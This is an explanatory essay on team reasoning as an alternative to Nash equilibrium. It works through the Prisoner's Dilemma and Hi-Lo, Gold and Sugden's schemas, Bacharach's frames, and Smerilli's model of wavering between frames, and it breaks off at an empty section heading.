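# Team reasoning as an alternative to Nash equilibrium in social dilemmas

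## What puzzle is team reasoning meant to solve?

Team reasoning is a theory in economics and philosophy of how people choose when the result also depends on what others choose. In ordinary decision theory, each person asks what she should do, given what she expects everyone else to do. A team reasoner asks what "we" should do, looks for the combination of actions that would be best for the group, and does her part. Economists and philosophers developed the theory largely in response to two simple games that ordinary decision theory handles poorly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who each ask the ordinary question end up with a result that both like less than another they could have reached. In Hi-Lo, asking that question doesn't settle what either player should choose, even though almost everyone finds the right choice easily.

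In game theory, a game has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs. A profile is a list of actions, one for each player. Every profile gives each player a payoff, which is a number representing how much she wants the outcome, all things considered. Experimenters pay participants in money, which is not quite the same as a payoff because people may care about more than their own earnings. Much of the dispute over cooperation is about this difference.

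### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, use the payoffs 10, 8, 6 and 0. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 10, 0 | 6, 6 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 8 by cooperating and 10 by defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. Defecting is therefore better for Player 1 whatever Player 2 does, so she doesn't need to predict Player 2's choice. Game theorists call such an action dominant. The payoffs are symmetrical, so defecting is dominant for Player 2 too.

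A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player would gain by changing only her own action. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 8 to 10 by defecting. The outcomes in which only one player cooperates are not equilibria either, because the cooperator could go from 0 to 6 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would drop from 6 to 0. It is the game's only equilibrium, and it leaves both players with 6 when they could have had 8. A social dilemma is a game in which individually best actions lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone than another available outcome. Gold and Sugden's everyday examples are voting, giving to a fund-raising appeal and cutting down on carbon fuels.

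In general form, the four payoffs are a for defecting on a cooperator, b for mutual cooperation, c for mutual defection and d for cooperating with a defector, with a > b > c > d. Most writers add the condition that b exceeds the average of a and d, as it does in the example, where 8 exceeds 5. If a were 20 instead of 10 and the other payoffs stayed the same, defecting would still dominate. But two players who tossed a coin to decide which of them would exploit the other could then expect 10 each, against 8 from cooperating, so it would no longer be obvious that mutual cooperation is best for the pair. Standard game theory doesn't need the condition, because the order of the payoffs already determines what a rational individual does, but the condition matters for a theory that starts from what is best for the group.

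Social dilemmas are puzzling because many people do not defect, and people disagree about whether defecting is rational. Gold and Sugden remark that if nearly everyone defected and thought it rational, one could accept the result as an unfortunate fact about rationality. Instead, some people find it completely obvious that a rational player defects, while others are just as sure that she cooperates. Each side has a true premise, since defecting is the action with the best result for me, but mutual defection is not the pair of actions with the best result for us.

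### How often people cooperate

The usual figure for the cooperation rate comes from David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis, which pooled experiments published between 1958 and 1992. Gold and Sugden cite it for a typical rate of 40 to 50 per cent when people play for money, anonymously and only once. Sally's overall average was 47.4 per cent across 37 studies, but it is a poor guide to any particular game, because rates in individual experiments ranged from 5 to almost 97 per cent and some of the games let players talk first.

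Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) report better controlled figures in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. In their study, 162 Nottingham students and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played eight games that all meet both payoff conditions, without learning any results in between. Depending on the game, 28 to 49 per cent of the students and 40 to 60 per cent of the online workers cooperated. Another 1,609 online workers played only one game each, so the sequence of games could not affect their choices, and 47 to 64 per cent of them cooperated. One of the eight games had payoffs of 600, 500, 400 and 40, which are almost in the same proportions as the 10, 8, 6, 0 example. In that game, a third of the students cooperated, as did about half of the online workers in either design. It is therefore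 safer to say that between three and six in ten people cooperate, depending on the stakes and on who is playing, than to cite Sally's range.

The fact that cooperation depends on the stakes is hard to reconcile with the standard analysis. Defecting is the dominant strategy whether the margins are wide or narrow, so a player who cares only about her own money should defect in all eight games. Only a quarter of the students did so, while two-thirds cooperated in some games and defected in others.

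Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that risk best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games. She measured risk as the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a lone cooperator loses, (c − d)/c. In the running example this is 6/6, the maximum when no payoff is negative. Temptation, (a − b)/a, mattered little. In an LSE blog post, she concluded that worry about being exploited does more than greed to keep people from cooperating.

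That conclusion has not held up well. Gächter and colleagues found that seven of her 73 one-shot and randomly rematched games violated the ordering a > b > c > d, and another 30 violated the condition on the average of a and d. In the remaining 36, the estimated effect of risk was less than a fifth of its original size and no longer statistically significant. A sample that small could miss a real effect, but their own experiments, which varied risk while holding the other incentives fixed, also found no significant effect. A larger gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, (b − c)/b, consistently raised cooperation. Among people who played only once, cooperation averaged about 52 per cent in the four games where that gain was small and 59 per cent in the four where it was large. We would expect this if some players consider what the two of them can gain together, though players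 who simply like to see others do well might respond the same way.

### Hi-Lo

A defender of the standard theory could attribute this cooperation to kindness or confusion and leave the account of rational choice unchanged. Hi-Lo is harder to explain this way because the players' interests coincide exactly, so kindness would not change what either player wants.

| | Player 2 chooses high | Player 2 chooses low |
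|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses high** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two people have lost each other in a crowd, and each can walk to one of two meeting points. They want to meet, and both would rather meet at the pleasanter one. Almost everyone who plays this kind of game chooses the better option; in one experiment that Gold and Sugden report, 54 of 56 Dutch students did. The puzzle is to explain why a rational player should choose it.

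Mutual high and mutual low are both Nash equilibria, since a player who switched alone would fall from 2 to 0 in the first case and from 1 to 0 in the second. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, point out a third equilibrium, in which each player picks high with probability 1/3 and low with probability 2/3. Each player's average payoff is then 2/3, less than the 1 each would get from mutual low.

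Game theorists have a reason for looking to equilibria that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of the subject. Suppose a theory of rationality picked out one profile as uniquely rational. Rational players would see this and could predict each other's actions. If the profile were not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so it would not be rational for that player to stick to it. A uniquely rational profile must therefore be an equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, but Hi-Lo has three, and the argument gives no way to choose among them.

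Each player chooses only her own strategy, so neither can pick the equilibrium they both prefer. The standard assumptions are that each player maximises her expected payoff given her beliefs, and that the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. High is the better choice for Player 1 if she thinks the chance of Player 2 choosing high is more than one in three. Player 2 will choose high if she thinks the same about Player 1. So Player 1 has to work out what Player 2 expects her to do, but that depends on what Player 1 has reason to do, which is the question she started with. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, call this a vicious circle. Reasoning through more levels of what the players know about each other does not break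 it.

Two players who each confidently expect the other to choose low will choose low themselves, and they end up with 1 each. Both maximise their expected payoffs, both are right about each other, and all of this can be common knowledge between them. Since every standard assumption holds while both players choose low, no valid argument leads from those assumptions to choosing high.

Gold and Colman reject the repair that occurs to most people, which is to treat the other player as an unknown and give her even odds of choosing high or low. On those odds, high has an expected payoff of ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 and low has ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, so Player 1 should choose high. But if this argument were a good one, Player 2, who is just as rational, could follow it too. She would foresee that Player 1 will choose high and would then choose high for certain, which contradicts the even odds the argument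 began with. High may still be the right choice, but this argument doesn't show that it is. Someone who believes that real players are less than perfectly rational can keep the even odds as a description of how people think, and most theories of imperfect rationality do predict high. Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to need imperfections to explain success in a game this transparent, and it is hard to disagree.

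Two other repairs are older. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1960 that people are very good at coordinating on whatever stands out, and mutual high stands out. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that standing out does not give a player a reason to act. Player 1 can notice that mutual high stands out and still have no reason to do her part in it, unless she already has reason to expect that Player 2 will do hers.

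John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added an axiom in 1988 that if one equilibrium is better for everyone than the others, rational players choose it. They admitted that it was a stopgap, and Harsanyi later gave it up because of Robert Aumann's argument about a different game, the Stag Hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if both go after a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 8 if the other goes for the stag and 7 if both chase hares, while a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Each hunter therefore wants the other to go for the stag whatever she plans to do herself, so her promise to go for the stag is no evidence that she will. Aumann's argument does not apply to Hi-Lo, where a player who means to choose low does not want the other to choose high. But in Hi-Lo the axiom still assumes that rational players choose high, which is what needed explaining.

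Gold and Sugden trace the problem in both games to the question each player asks. In Hi-Lo, "What should I do?" has no determinate answer, while "What should we do?" has an easy one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first question has an answer that many people reject, and the second has at least a credible one. Hi-Lo therefore gives a reason to change the question that doesn't depend on wanting to justify cooperation. But a player who trusts her partner to choose high in Hi-Lo has every reason to choose high herself, whereas a player who trusts her partner to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma can still gain 2 by defecting. Someone could therefore accept the "we" question as the solution to Hi-Lo and reject it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

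### Where the idea came from

Schelling described the game that the economist Michael Bacharach named Hi-Lo in the 1990s, but David Hodgson was the first to draw a philosophical conclusion from it. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), he used it to argue that following the rules with the best consequences is different from choosing the act with the best consequences in each case. Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980) turned this point into a rule that each person should join with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best results possible, given what the non-cooperators do. In 1989, Gilbert proposed that people can form a "plural subject" by openly expressing a commitment to one another, and Susan Hurley argued that whether the individual or the group should act is itself a matter for deliberation.

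Sugden (1993) introduced team reasoning to economics in *Thinking as a Team*. He started from the observation that thousands of people give voluntarily to charities and public goods in ways that self-interest does not seem to explain. Bacharach (1999) added uncertainty about who is on the team. In his model, a player chooses as a team member with some probability and otherwise as an individual. His unfinished book *Beyond Individual Choice*, which Gold and Sugden edited for publication in 2006 after his death, added a psychological explanation, in which whether a player asks "What should I do?" or "What should we do?" depends on her frame, the set of concepts she uses to think about her situation.

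## How does a team reasoner get from "we" to "I should cooperate"?

A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", but she has to reason alone and controls only her own action. Gold and Sugden try to show that she can get from the group's answer to her own action by steps as strict as those of ordinary decision theory. They are responding to sceptics who suspect that team reasoning is either individual reasoning with unusual preferences or not reasoning at all. So they write out each step as a list of premises followed by a conclusion, which they call a schema.

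### Practical reasoning as an argument

Gold and Sugden model their account of practical reasoning on logic. An argument in logic is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For example, if no mountain in England is higher than 1,000 metres, and Snowdon is 1,085 metres high, then Snowdon is not in England. Practical reasoning ends in a decision about what to do, so it needs a different test, which they take from Bacharach. Under this test, a way of reasoning is valid for a class of games if it leads only to choices that tend to bring success, as measured by the payoffs. Such reasoning is instrumental, meaning that it is about how best to reach a given goal.

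For one person with two options, the schema is short:

1. I must choose left or right.
2. Left leads to outcome O1.
3. Right leads to outcome O2.
4. I want O1 more than O2.

So I should choose left.

Few people would object to that. Now suppose you and I each choose left or right. We know the outcome of each of the four possible combinations, and we want the outcome of (left, left) most. It seems to follow that we should choose (left, left). Gold and Sugden argue that anyone who accepts the individual schema should accept this collective one too, because the two differ only in who the agent is.

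To resist this reasoning, someone has to deny that a group can be an agent. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, consider two reasons for denying it. The first is that wanting and choosing are mental states, and a group has no mind. They reply by rewriting the collective schema so that it describes only what individuals know, want and do. The second is that groups don't exist as agents in their own right. Carol Rovane and Philip Pettit argue that some groups do, provided they are committed to keeping their judgments consistent. Gold and Sugden don't need to settle this, because their theory requires individuals to reason as members of a group but doesn't require the group to have a mind. Two strangers pushing a stalled car would probably not meet Rovane and Pettit's condition, but each can still work out what "we" should do and then do her part.

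### The schema for one member

Let S be a set of players and U a team payoff function, which assigns each outcome a number measuring how good it is for the group. A player identifies with S if she thinks of S as a single agent with one objective, and of herself as part of that agent.

Gold and Sugden ask the reader to imagine the members of S at an open meeting. Someone announces that they all identify with S, that they all want U to be as high as possible, and that profile A gives a higher U than any other. Everyone agrees to each point aloud, and they conclude that each of them should do her part of A. Because everyone hears everyone else agree, the premises become common knowledge without further effort. Players in a one-shot game hold no such meeting, so the version for a single member has to include the common knowledge among its premises:

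1. I am a member of S.
2. Every member of S identifies with S, and this is common knowledge in S.
3. Every member of S wants U to be as high as possible, and this is common knowledge in S.
4. Profile A gives a higher U than any other profile, and this is common knowledge in S.

So I should choose my part of A.

Premise 1 is needed because it connects the reasoner to the plan. A spectator at a football match may see the home side as one agent with one aim, and may even know its best move, but the team's plan contains no action for her.

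Premise 2 makes the group the agent, so it is false if Player 1 thinks as a member of the pair but Player 2 thinks as an individual. Neither player can then use the schema. This is a severe restriction, because strangers in a laboratory can hardly be certain how the other person sees things. Bacharach and Sugden each replace the premise with a different, weaker one.

Identifying with S means treating it as having some objective, and premise 3 settles which one. Without that premise, two players could both think of themselves as a team and still have no common plan. Suppose that, in the variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting on a cooperator yields 20, Player 1 wants the highest average payoff for the pair, while Player 2 wants them to do as well as they can on equal terms. Player 1 will rank highest the outcomes in which one player defects and the other cooperates, which average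 10, while Player 2 will prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 8 each.

Suppose instead that both players want the highest average. Premise 4 now fails, because (cooperate, defect) and (defect, cooperate) tie at 10. If the players could talk, they could agree that exactly one of them should defect and toss a coin to decide which, but without communication they have no way of knowing which of them it should be. Two people who have lost each other face the same problem when they could meet at either of two equally pleasant places. Gold and Sugden leave open what team reasoners should do when there is no unique best profile.

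The premises require common knowledge that both players identify with the group, because it is not enough for both to identify and for each to know that the other does. Suppose these conditions hold, but Player 1 wrongly believes that Player 2 doubts whether she identifies. As far as Player 1 can tell, Player 2 cannot use the schema and will probably choose as an individual. This mistake about Player 2's beliefs is enough to break the argument. Common knowledge rules out such doubts at every level, so each member can go through the argument alone and arrive at her part of the same profile without communicating.

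### Running it on the two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 10, 8, 6 and 0, S contains both players. Gold and Sugden let U be the average of the two players' payoffs in this example, although what a team should want is a separate question.

| Player 1, Player 2 | Payoffs | U |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 8, 8 | uC = 8 |
| cooperate, defect | 0, 10 | uF = 5 |
| defect, cooperate | 10, 0 | uF = 5 |
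| defect, defect | 6, 6 | uD = 6 |

(Cooperate, cooperate) is the best profile because only it has a U of 8. Suppose this is common knowledge, as are the players' identification with the group and their objective. Player 1 then concludes that she should cooperate, because cooperating is her part of the best profile. Player 2 reasons the same way.

Very little depends on defining U as the average. Any U that treats the players alike and rises when both are better off will rank mutual cooperation above mutual defection. The condition that b exceeds the average of a and d makes it natural to rank mutual cooperation above one-sided defection too. Once uC is the highest value, the order of the other two doesn't affect the simple schema, but it does matter when a player is unsure whether the other identifies with the group.

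Hi-Lo requires even fewer assumptions because the players get equal payoffs in every outcome. Their interests never conflict, so U can be the payoff they share. The best profile is (high, high), so each player should choose high.

Hardly anyone who chooses high consciously works through four premises. Karpus and Gold place the theory at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, where a theory specifies a system's goal and the logic behind its output but not how the brain produces that output. A player can therefore be a team reasoner without being able to state the argument.

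### Why the conclusion has no "if"

With best-reply reasoning in Hi-Lo, Player 1 can conclude only that she should match Player 2's choice. She can't work out what that choice will be, because it depends on what Player 2 expects her to choose. None of the four premises of team reasoning is a prediction of what anyone will do, so a team reasoner avoids this circularity and can conclude "I should choose high" unconditionally.

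Gold (2014), in *Team reasoning and cooperation*, adds that the advice depends on beliefs about whether the others identify with the group, though not on beliefs about what they will do. The advice is still conditional, but this condition is less of a problem. In Hi-Lo, what Player 2 chooses depends on what she expects Player 1 to choose, which is what Player 1 is trying to decide. Whether Player 2 thinks of the two of them as a team need not depend on that decision, so Player 1 can form a view about it before deciding.

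A team reasoner still needs some reason to believe that the others are team reasoners too. In *Team reasoning and shared intention*, Roth (2014) asks what entitles her to this belief and argues that some answers conflict with the reason for introducing team reasoning. Roth concludes that team reasoning can be fundamentally different from individual instrumental reasoning only if this belief can be rational without being based on evidence.

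Roth is right that the schema assumes premise 2 without supporting it. But it isn't clear that ordinary evidence for the premise would turn team reasoning back into individual reasoning. Suppose Player 1 has excellent evidence that Player 2 is a team reasoner. In Hi-Lo, she could predict from this that Player 2 will choose high, and choose high herself as an individual's best reply, so the two kinds of reasoning would be hard to tell apart. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an individual reasoner with the same evidence would predict cooperation and defect, for a payoff of 10. A team reasoner would cooperate, so the two would use the same belief differently, wherever it came from.

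In the Prisoner's Dilemma, best-reply reasoning and team reasoning both lead to unconditional conclusions. Best-reply reasoning leads each player to defect, because defecting is dominant, whereas team reasoning leads each player to cooperate.

### From the group's "should" to mine

The last line of the schema moves from what the group should do to what one member should do. Bacharach thought this step was inevitable. If I am convinced that you and I should pass each other on the left, he argued, I must also think that I should pass you on the left. He regarded this as a standard rule of deontic logic, the logic of what ought to be. Under this rule, nobody can coherently will something without also willing what she knows follows from it.

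Gold notes that not everyone accepts that rule. Even if two removal men should carry a piano down the stairs together, it doesn't follow that one should pick up his end when the other has gone home. The simple schema avoids such cases because its premises hold only when every member is in a position to reach the matching conclusion, and rational members will act on it. Versions of the theory in which some members may not identify with the group rely more heavily on the step from "we should" to "I should".

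Gold also defends the step by comparing a team with a person over time. Suppose a student's best plan is to revise every evening this week, but tonight she would rather go out. To get from "this plan is best for me" to "I should revise tonight", she has to treat the interests of her whole self as a reason for the self who is choosing now. Theorists of choice over time have long struggled to explain why she should, because her incentives tonight can differ from those of her whole self. Team reasoning is therefore no worse off than the theory it competes with. This is a fair reply to a critic who accepts the step for individuals and rejects it for teams, but it doesn't prove that the step is valid in either case.

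### Two valid arguments with different answers

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Player 1 now seems to have two good arguments. One is that she prefers 10 to 8 and 6 to 0, so she should defect. The other is that the pair prefers a U of 8 to a U of 6 or 5, so she should cooperate. If both arguments are valid and all their premises are true, she should both defect and cooperate, which is impossible.

Gold and Sugden answer that both arguments are valid but that no one can use them together, because their premises are inconsistent. The argument for defecting treats Player 1 as an agent with her own objective, while the argument for cooperating treats her as part of a single agent that includes Player 2. Instrumental reasoning has to start from an agent with an aim, so an argument of this kind is valid relative to a unit of agency, the person or group that counts as choosing. If Player 1 asks partway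 through the team argument whether she would get 10 by defecting, she has switched the agent from the team to herself.

A real person may feel drawn to reason both as an individual and as a member of the pair. Gold and Sugden compare her to someone who is drawn to two options and can't form a preference between them. Instrumental rationality can't determine what that person should want, or which way Player 1 should reason. It is disputed whether some richer kind of rationality could.

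This removes the contradiction but makes team reasoning less predictive. The individual theory predicts that everyone defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The simple schema predicts nothing about a given player until someone specifies how she sees herself, so team reasoning needs a separate account of when people identify with a group. Without one, a defender could explain any pattern of choices after the fact by saying that the cooperators identified with the group and the defectors did not.

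### A team of one

The schema also allows S to contain only one member, say Player 1. Premise 1 is then the trivial statement that she belongs to a set containing only herself, and premise 2 amounts to her seeing herself as an agent. U is her own payoff, and the best "profile" is her own best action. This is ordinary individual reasoning, so the standard theory is a special case of team reasoning, as it already was in Bacharach's 1999 model.

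When S contains only Player 1, Player 2's action is one of the circumstances that Player 1 has to allow for. Player 1 then compares two options, cooperating and defecting, and defecting gives her more whatever Player 2 does. When S contains both players, she compares four profiles, and cooperating is her part of the best one. The same schema therefore yields both answers, depending on who is in S. This is why Gold and Colman can say that team reasoning leaves the standard assumptions about rationality intact, since it gives up only the assumption that every agent is an individual.

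### Profiles and replies

Gold and Sugden redescribe Nash equilibrium as a relation between the choices of players who each identify with a group of one. To test for equilibrium, one changes only one player's action at a time. To test whether a profile is best for the team, one compares its U with that of every other profile, including those that require several players to change at once.

In Hi-Lo, (low, low) is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching alone. The equilibrium test covers only such one-player switches, and reaching (high, high) would require both players to switch. A team reasoner compares (low, low) with (high, high) using the same payoffs but a different range of alternatives.

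In the Prisoner's Dilemma, team reasoning also changes the measure of success. A player who alone abandons mutual cooperation gains 2 for herself but lowers U from 8 to 5, so a team reasoner has no reason to defect. This difference also lets the theory escape von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument that a uniquely rational profile must be an equilibrium. They assumed that a player who could do better for herself by departing from the profile would have reason to do so, which is true of someone choosing as an individual but need not be true of someone choosing as part of a pair.

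Equilibrium and team reasoning can lead to different outcomes in Hawk–Dove, a game that Gold and Sugden use for another purpose. Two people want the same resource. A dove offers to share it but backs down if the other demands everything, while a hawk demands everything and will fight for it. Two doves get 2 each, two hawks get −5 each, and a hawk who meets a dove gets 3 while the dove gets nothing. One equilibrium is for Player 1 to play hawk and Player 2 to play dove, since by switching Player 1 would drop from 3 to 2 and Player 2 from 0 to −5. Each may correctly expect the other's action and intend her own, yet it would be strange to say that they are acting together. If U is the average payoff, it is 1.5 in this equilibrium and 2 at (dove, dove), the best profile for the pair. But (dove, dove) is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 3 by switching to hawk.

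A team reasoner's profile can fail to be an equilibrium of the original game, in which each player has their own payoffs. If each player instead adopted U as their own payoff and kept reasoning as an individual, the team's best profile would be an equilibrium, since no switch could raise U above its maximum. But worse profiles could also be equilibria, as (low, low) is in Hi-Lo, where adopting U changes nothing. Gold credits Bacharach with the general proof. Team reasoning gives the players a way to choose among these equilibria, which the shared objective alone does not.

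Individual and team reasoning sometimes lead to the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell them apart. In Hi-Lo, two players might choose high as individuals because each wrongly assumes the other is equally likely to choose high or low. Two others might choose high because it is their part of the best combination of choices for the pair. Gold and Sugden add that conventional game theory can't determine whether (high, high) counts as a Nash equilibrium when team reasoners choose it. It meets the definition for the payoffs in the table, but those payoffs don't motivate the players in the standard way.

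## How does Bacharach explain the switch to "we", and what if the other player has not switched?

The four-premise argument for cooperating works only if the players already identify with the group and all know that the others do too. Michael Bacharach tried to explain how a player comes to identify with the group. He also worked out what she should do when she identifies with it but can't be sure that the other player does.

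### Why a player doesn't choose her frame

A person's frame is the set of concepts she uses to think about her situation. Bacharach compared it to the axes of a graph, because it determines which thoughts she can have at that moment, just as the axes determine which points one can plot. A person frames the other player and herself as well as the options and their results. She can ask "What should we do?" only if she frames the two of them as "we".

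Gold and Sugden report that Bacharach often illustrated the switch to "we" with the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Someone who sees the duck doesn't choose it over the rabbit. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma may likewise see a problem for herself or a problem for the pair, and which one she sees depends on psychological processes she doesn't control. Many concepts can be combined, so a person can see a mark as a triangle, as blue and as being on the left. But Bacharach thought that nobody can take the "I" and "we" views at once, just as nobody can see the same marks as letters and as geometric shapes at the same moment.

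Bacharach rejected the idea that players choose the more useful frame. The philosopher David Gauthier had proposed in 1975 that each player should adopt the description of the game that would lead to the best result for everyone if they all adopted it. Smerilli (2010), in *We-thinking and vacillation between frames*, quotes Bacharach's reply from his notes. He thought that changing one's description for convenience is like changing one's beliefs for convenience, and that "surely you must describe the world as you find it". His theory also rules out such a choice, because a player would need a goal by which to compare the frames, and in this theory every goal belongs to some agent. A player who asks which frame will earn her more is already thinking as an individual, and one who asks which is better for the pair is already thinking as a member of it.

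People can still influence each other's frames. Bacharach's example, in notes that Gold and Sugden quote, is the question "Would you like to dance?" Margaret Gilbert would treat it as the first step towards a mutual commitment. For Bacharach, it is one person's attempt to get the other to see dancing as something they could do together.

Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, distinguishes several steps that the word "framing" covers. In the 1980s, many shoppers cared whether an orange came from South Africa. A shopper could fail to notice the label, notice it and think it irrelevant, or think it relevant and buy the orange anyway. Similarly, a player could notice that she and the other player have a common interest without thinking of the two of them as "us". Bacharach allowed for this gap, but he attributed the move to "us" to another psychological process, which he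 called affiliation, rather than to a decision. He also assumed for simplicity that everyone who identifies with the group goes on to reason as a team member. He gave the general case in a footnote. If a player identifies with probability v, and identifying leads to team reasoning with probability p, she reasons as a team member with probability pv.

Identifying must involve more than having the concept "we", because a team reasoner who worries that the other player may be thinking as an individual also has the concept of individual reasoning. Smerilli notes that Gold and Sugden made this point in their edition of Bacharach's book. They concluded that someone who identifies has also become committed to putting the group's reasons ahead of her own. The comparison with seeing a picture doesn't explain where this commitment comes from.

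### What in a game prompts "we"

Bacharach took some of the triggers from social psychology, such as belonging to the same social category, facing a common fate or meeting face to face. He also thought that two features of the payoffs could encourage or discourage identification.

The first is strong interdependence. A game has it, roughly, if some Nash equilibrium is worse for every player than another outcome they could reach. According to Smerilli (2014), in *New Perspectives on Cooperation and Team Reasoning*, a player perceives it by seeing three things: both players prefer some outcome to another, they can reach the better one together but neither can be sure of reaching it alone, and ordinary individual reasoning could leave them at the worse one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 10, 8, 6 and 0, the better outcome is mutual cooperation and the worse one is mutual defection. In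 Hi-Lo, they are mutual high and mutual low. Bacharach hypothesized that a player who perceives strong interdependence is more likely to think as "we".

Bacharach thought the other feature, the chance of being double-crossed, makes players less likely to identify with the team. A player faces this risk when the other could gain by abandoning the team's best profile while the player sticks to it. Karpus and Gold point out that the Prisoner's Dilemma has this feature and Hi-Lo does not. Deserting mutual cooperation raises a player's payoff from 8 to 10, while switching to low when both would have played high reduces it from 2 to 0. Bacharach therefore has a reason to expect nearly everyone to adopt the "we" frame in Hi-Lo, but only some players to adopt it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

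In Smerilli's definition, Player 2 double-crosses Player 1 if she defects while believing that Player 1 will cooperate and expects her to cooperate too. To fear this, Player 1 has to imagine Player 2 understanding the team's plan and using it for her own benefit. Player 1 therefore has to think about "we" and "I" together, which is hard to reconcile with Bacharach's view that nobody can be in both frames at once. Gold takes him to mean something simpler, that the player attends to whichever stands out more, the common interest or the risk of a double-cross, without deliberating about which frame to use.

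An alternative, which Bacharach considered in earlier work, is that players identify as a group when their interests agree overall. The economists Daniel Zizzo and Jonathan Tan call this agreement "game harmony" and, in its simplest form, measure it by the correlation between the two players' payoffs across outcomes. Karpus and Gold report that such measures predict cooperation in some two-player games with two actions each. But game harmony doesn't reflect which player can bring about which outcome, so it can't show whether a player would gain by double-crossing the other. Smerilli illustrates this with two games. One is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1. The other has the same payoffs, except that when one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets 4 and the defector 1. The correlation is −0.8 in both games, but in the second game cooperating is dominant,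 so an individual reasoner and a team reasoner would both cooperate.

### Smerilli's model of wavering

Bacharach described what pulls a player towards "we" more fully than what pulls her back to "I". Smerilli models both, with a player who wavers between the two frames until she has to act.

A player in the "I" frame considers the Nash equilibrium. The more U would rise if both players moved to the team's best profile, the more likely she is to switch to "we". A player in the "we" frame considers the team's best profile, and the more each player could gain by deserting it alone, the more likely she is to switch back. Let q be the chance of switching from "I" to "we" at each step, and p the chance of switching from "we" to "I" (a different p from the one in Bacharach's footnote). After many steps the probability of being in the "we" frame, ω, settles at the level where switches in the two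 directions balance:

ωp = (1 − ω)q, so ω = q/(p + q).

Except in extreme cases, the frame she started in makes no difference.

In Smerilli's worked example, a game with three actions, the team's best profile gives each player 10 and the only equilibrium gives each 1. A player who alone deserts the best profile can get 15. If U is the average payoff, moving from the equilibrium to the best profile raises U by 9. Each player could gain 5 by deserting alone, and these two gains add up to 10. If q and p are proportional to 9 and 10, ω is 9/(9 + 10), or about 47 per cent.

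In Hi-Lo, nobody gains by deviating from mutual high, so a player who reaches the "we" frame stays there. A player in the "I" frame who considers mutual low still has a reason to leave that frame. Players therefore stop wavering and choose high, as almost everyone does in experiments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player in the "we" frame favors mutual cooperation but sees that she could gain individually by defecting. In the "I" frame she favors defection but sees that both players would do better by cooperating. She therefore keeps wavering, and her choice depends on which frame she is in when she has to choose.

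The model explains why the two games differ, but it doesn't yield a reliable number for ω. With payoffs 10, 8, 6 and 0, the team gains 2 and the individual temptations add up to 4, so the formula from the worked example gives ω = 1/3. It also gives 1/3 for payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, but Smerilli reports 1/2 for that game, which would follow from counting only one player's temptation. The theory doesn't establish which way of counting is right, or that the chances of switching should be proportional to the temptations at all. Smerilli also acknowledges that the model leaves out influences such as the labels on the actions and the players' sense of belonging to a group.

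### Reasoning with a partner who may not identify

Suppose Player 1 has come to think as "we" and doesn't know whether Player 2 has. Bacharach's answer is circumspect team reasoning. Let T be the team, meaning those members of the group S who in fact identify with it. Each player belongs to T with probability ω, independently of the other. A plan assigns an action to every member of S, but a player carries out her part only if she turns out to belong to T. In Gold and Sugden's version, the argument for one member runs:

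1. I am a member of T.
2. Every member of T identifies with S.
3. Every member of T wants U to be as high as possible.
4. Plan P gives a higher U than any other plan, given what people outside T do.

So I should do my part of P.

Premises 2 to 4 must be common knowledge in a conditional sense. Every member of T knows them, every member knows that anyone else who is a member knows them, and so on, even if no member knows who the others are. Gold and Sugden compare this to a secret organisation divided into cells. Every recruit swears the same oath and learns that all members swear it, so she knows what any other member has sworn but not whether a given stranger is a member.

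The team consists of those who identify, but U still measures what is good for everyone in S. If Player 1 identifies and Player 2 doesn't, Player 1 is the only member of the team but still pursues the good of both players. Gold and Sugden explain that Bacharach's theory requires this because identification is a person's response to the situation. Player 1 comes to think of "the two of us" before she knows whether Player 2 does, so the group she identifies with can't depend on whether Player 2 also identifies.

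The members of T also need to know ω. Gold and Colman explain that in Bacharach's own presentation, all the players know it. Gold and Sugden limit this knowledge to players who identify with the group, because a player with no concept of "we" could hardly have a view about how likely others are to think in those terms. They suggest that a player who comes to see the game as a problem for "us" also gets some sense of how likely others are to see it that way. Gold and Colman mention that individual reasoners might instead understand the "we" frame without being motivated by it, in which case they could know ω too.

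Which version is right makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an individual reasoner defects whatever she believes. It could matter a great deal in Hi-Lo, because an individual reasoner who knew that more than a third of people are team reasoners, and that team reasoners choose high, would choose high herself as a best reply.

### When cooperating is the best plan

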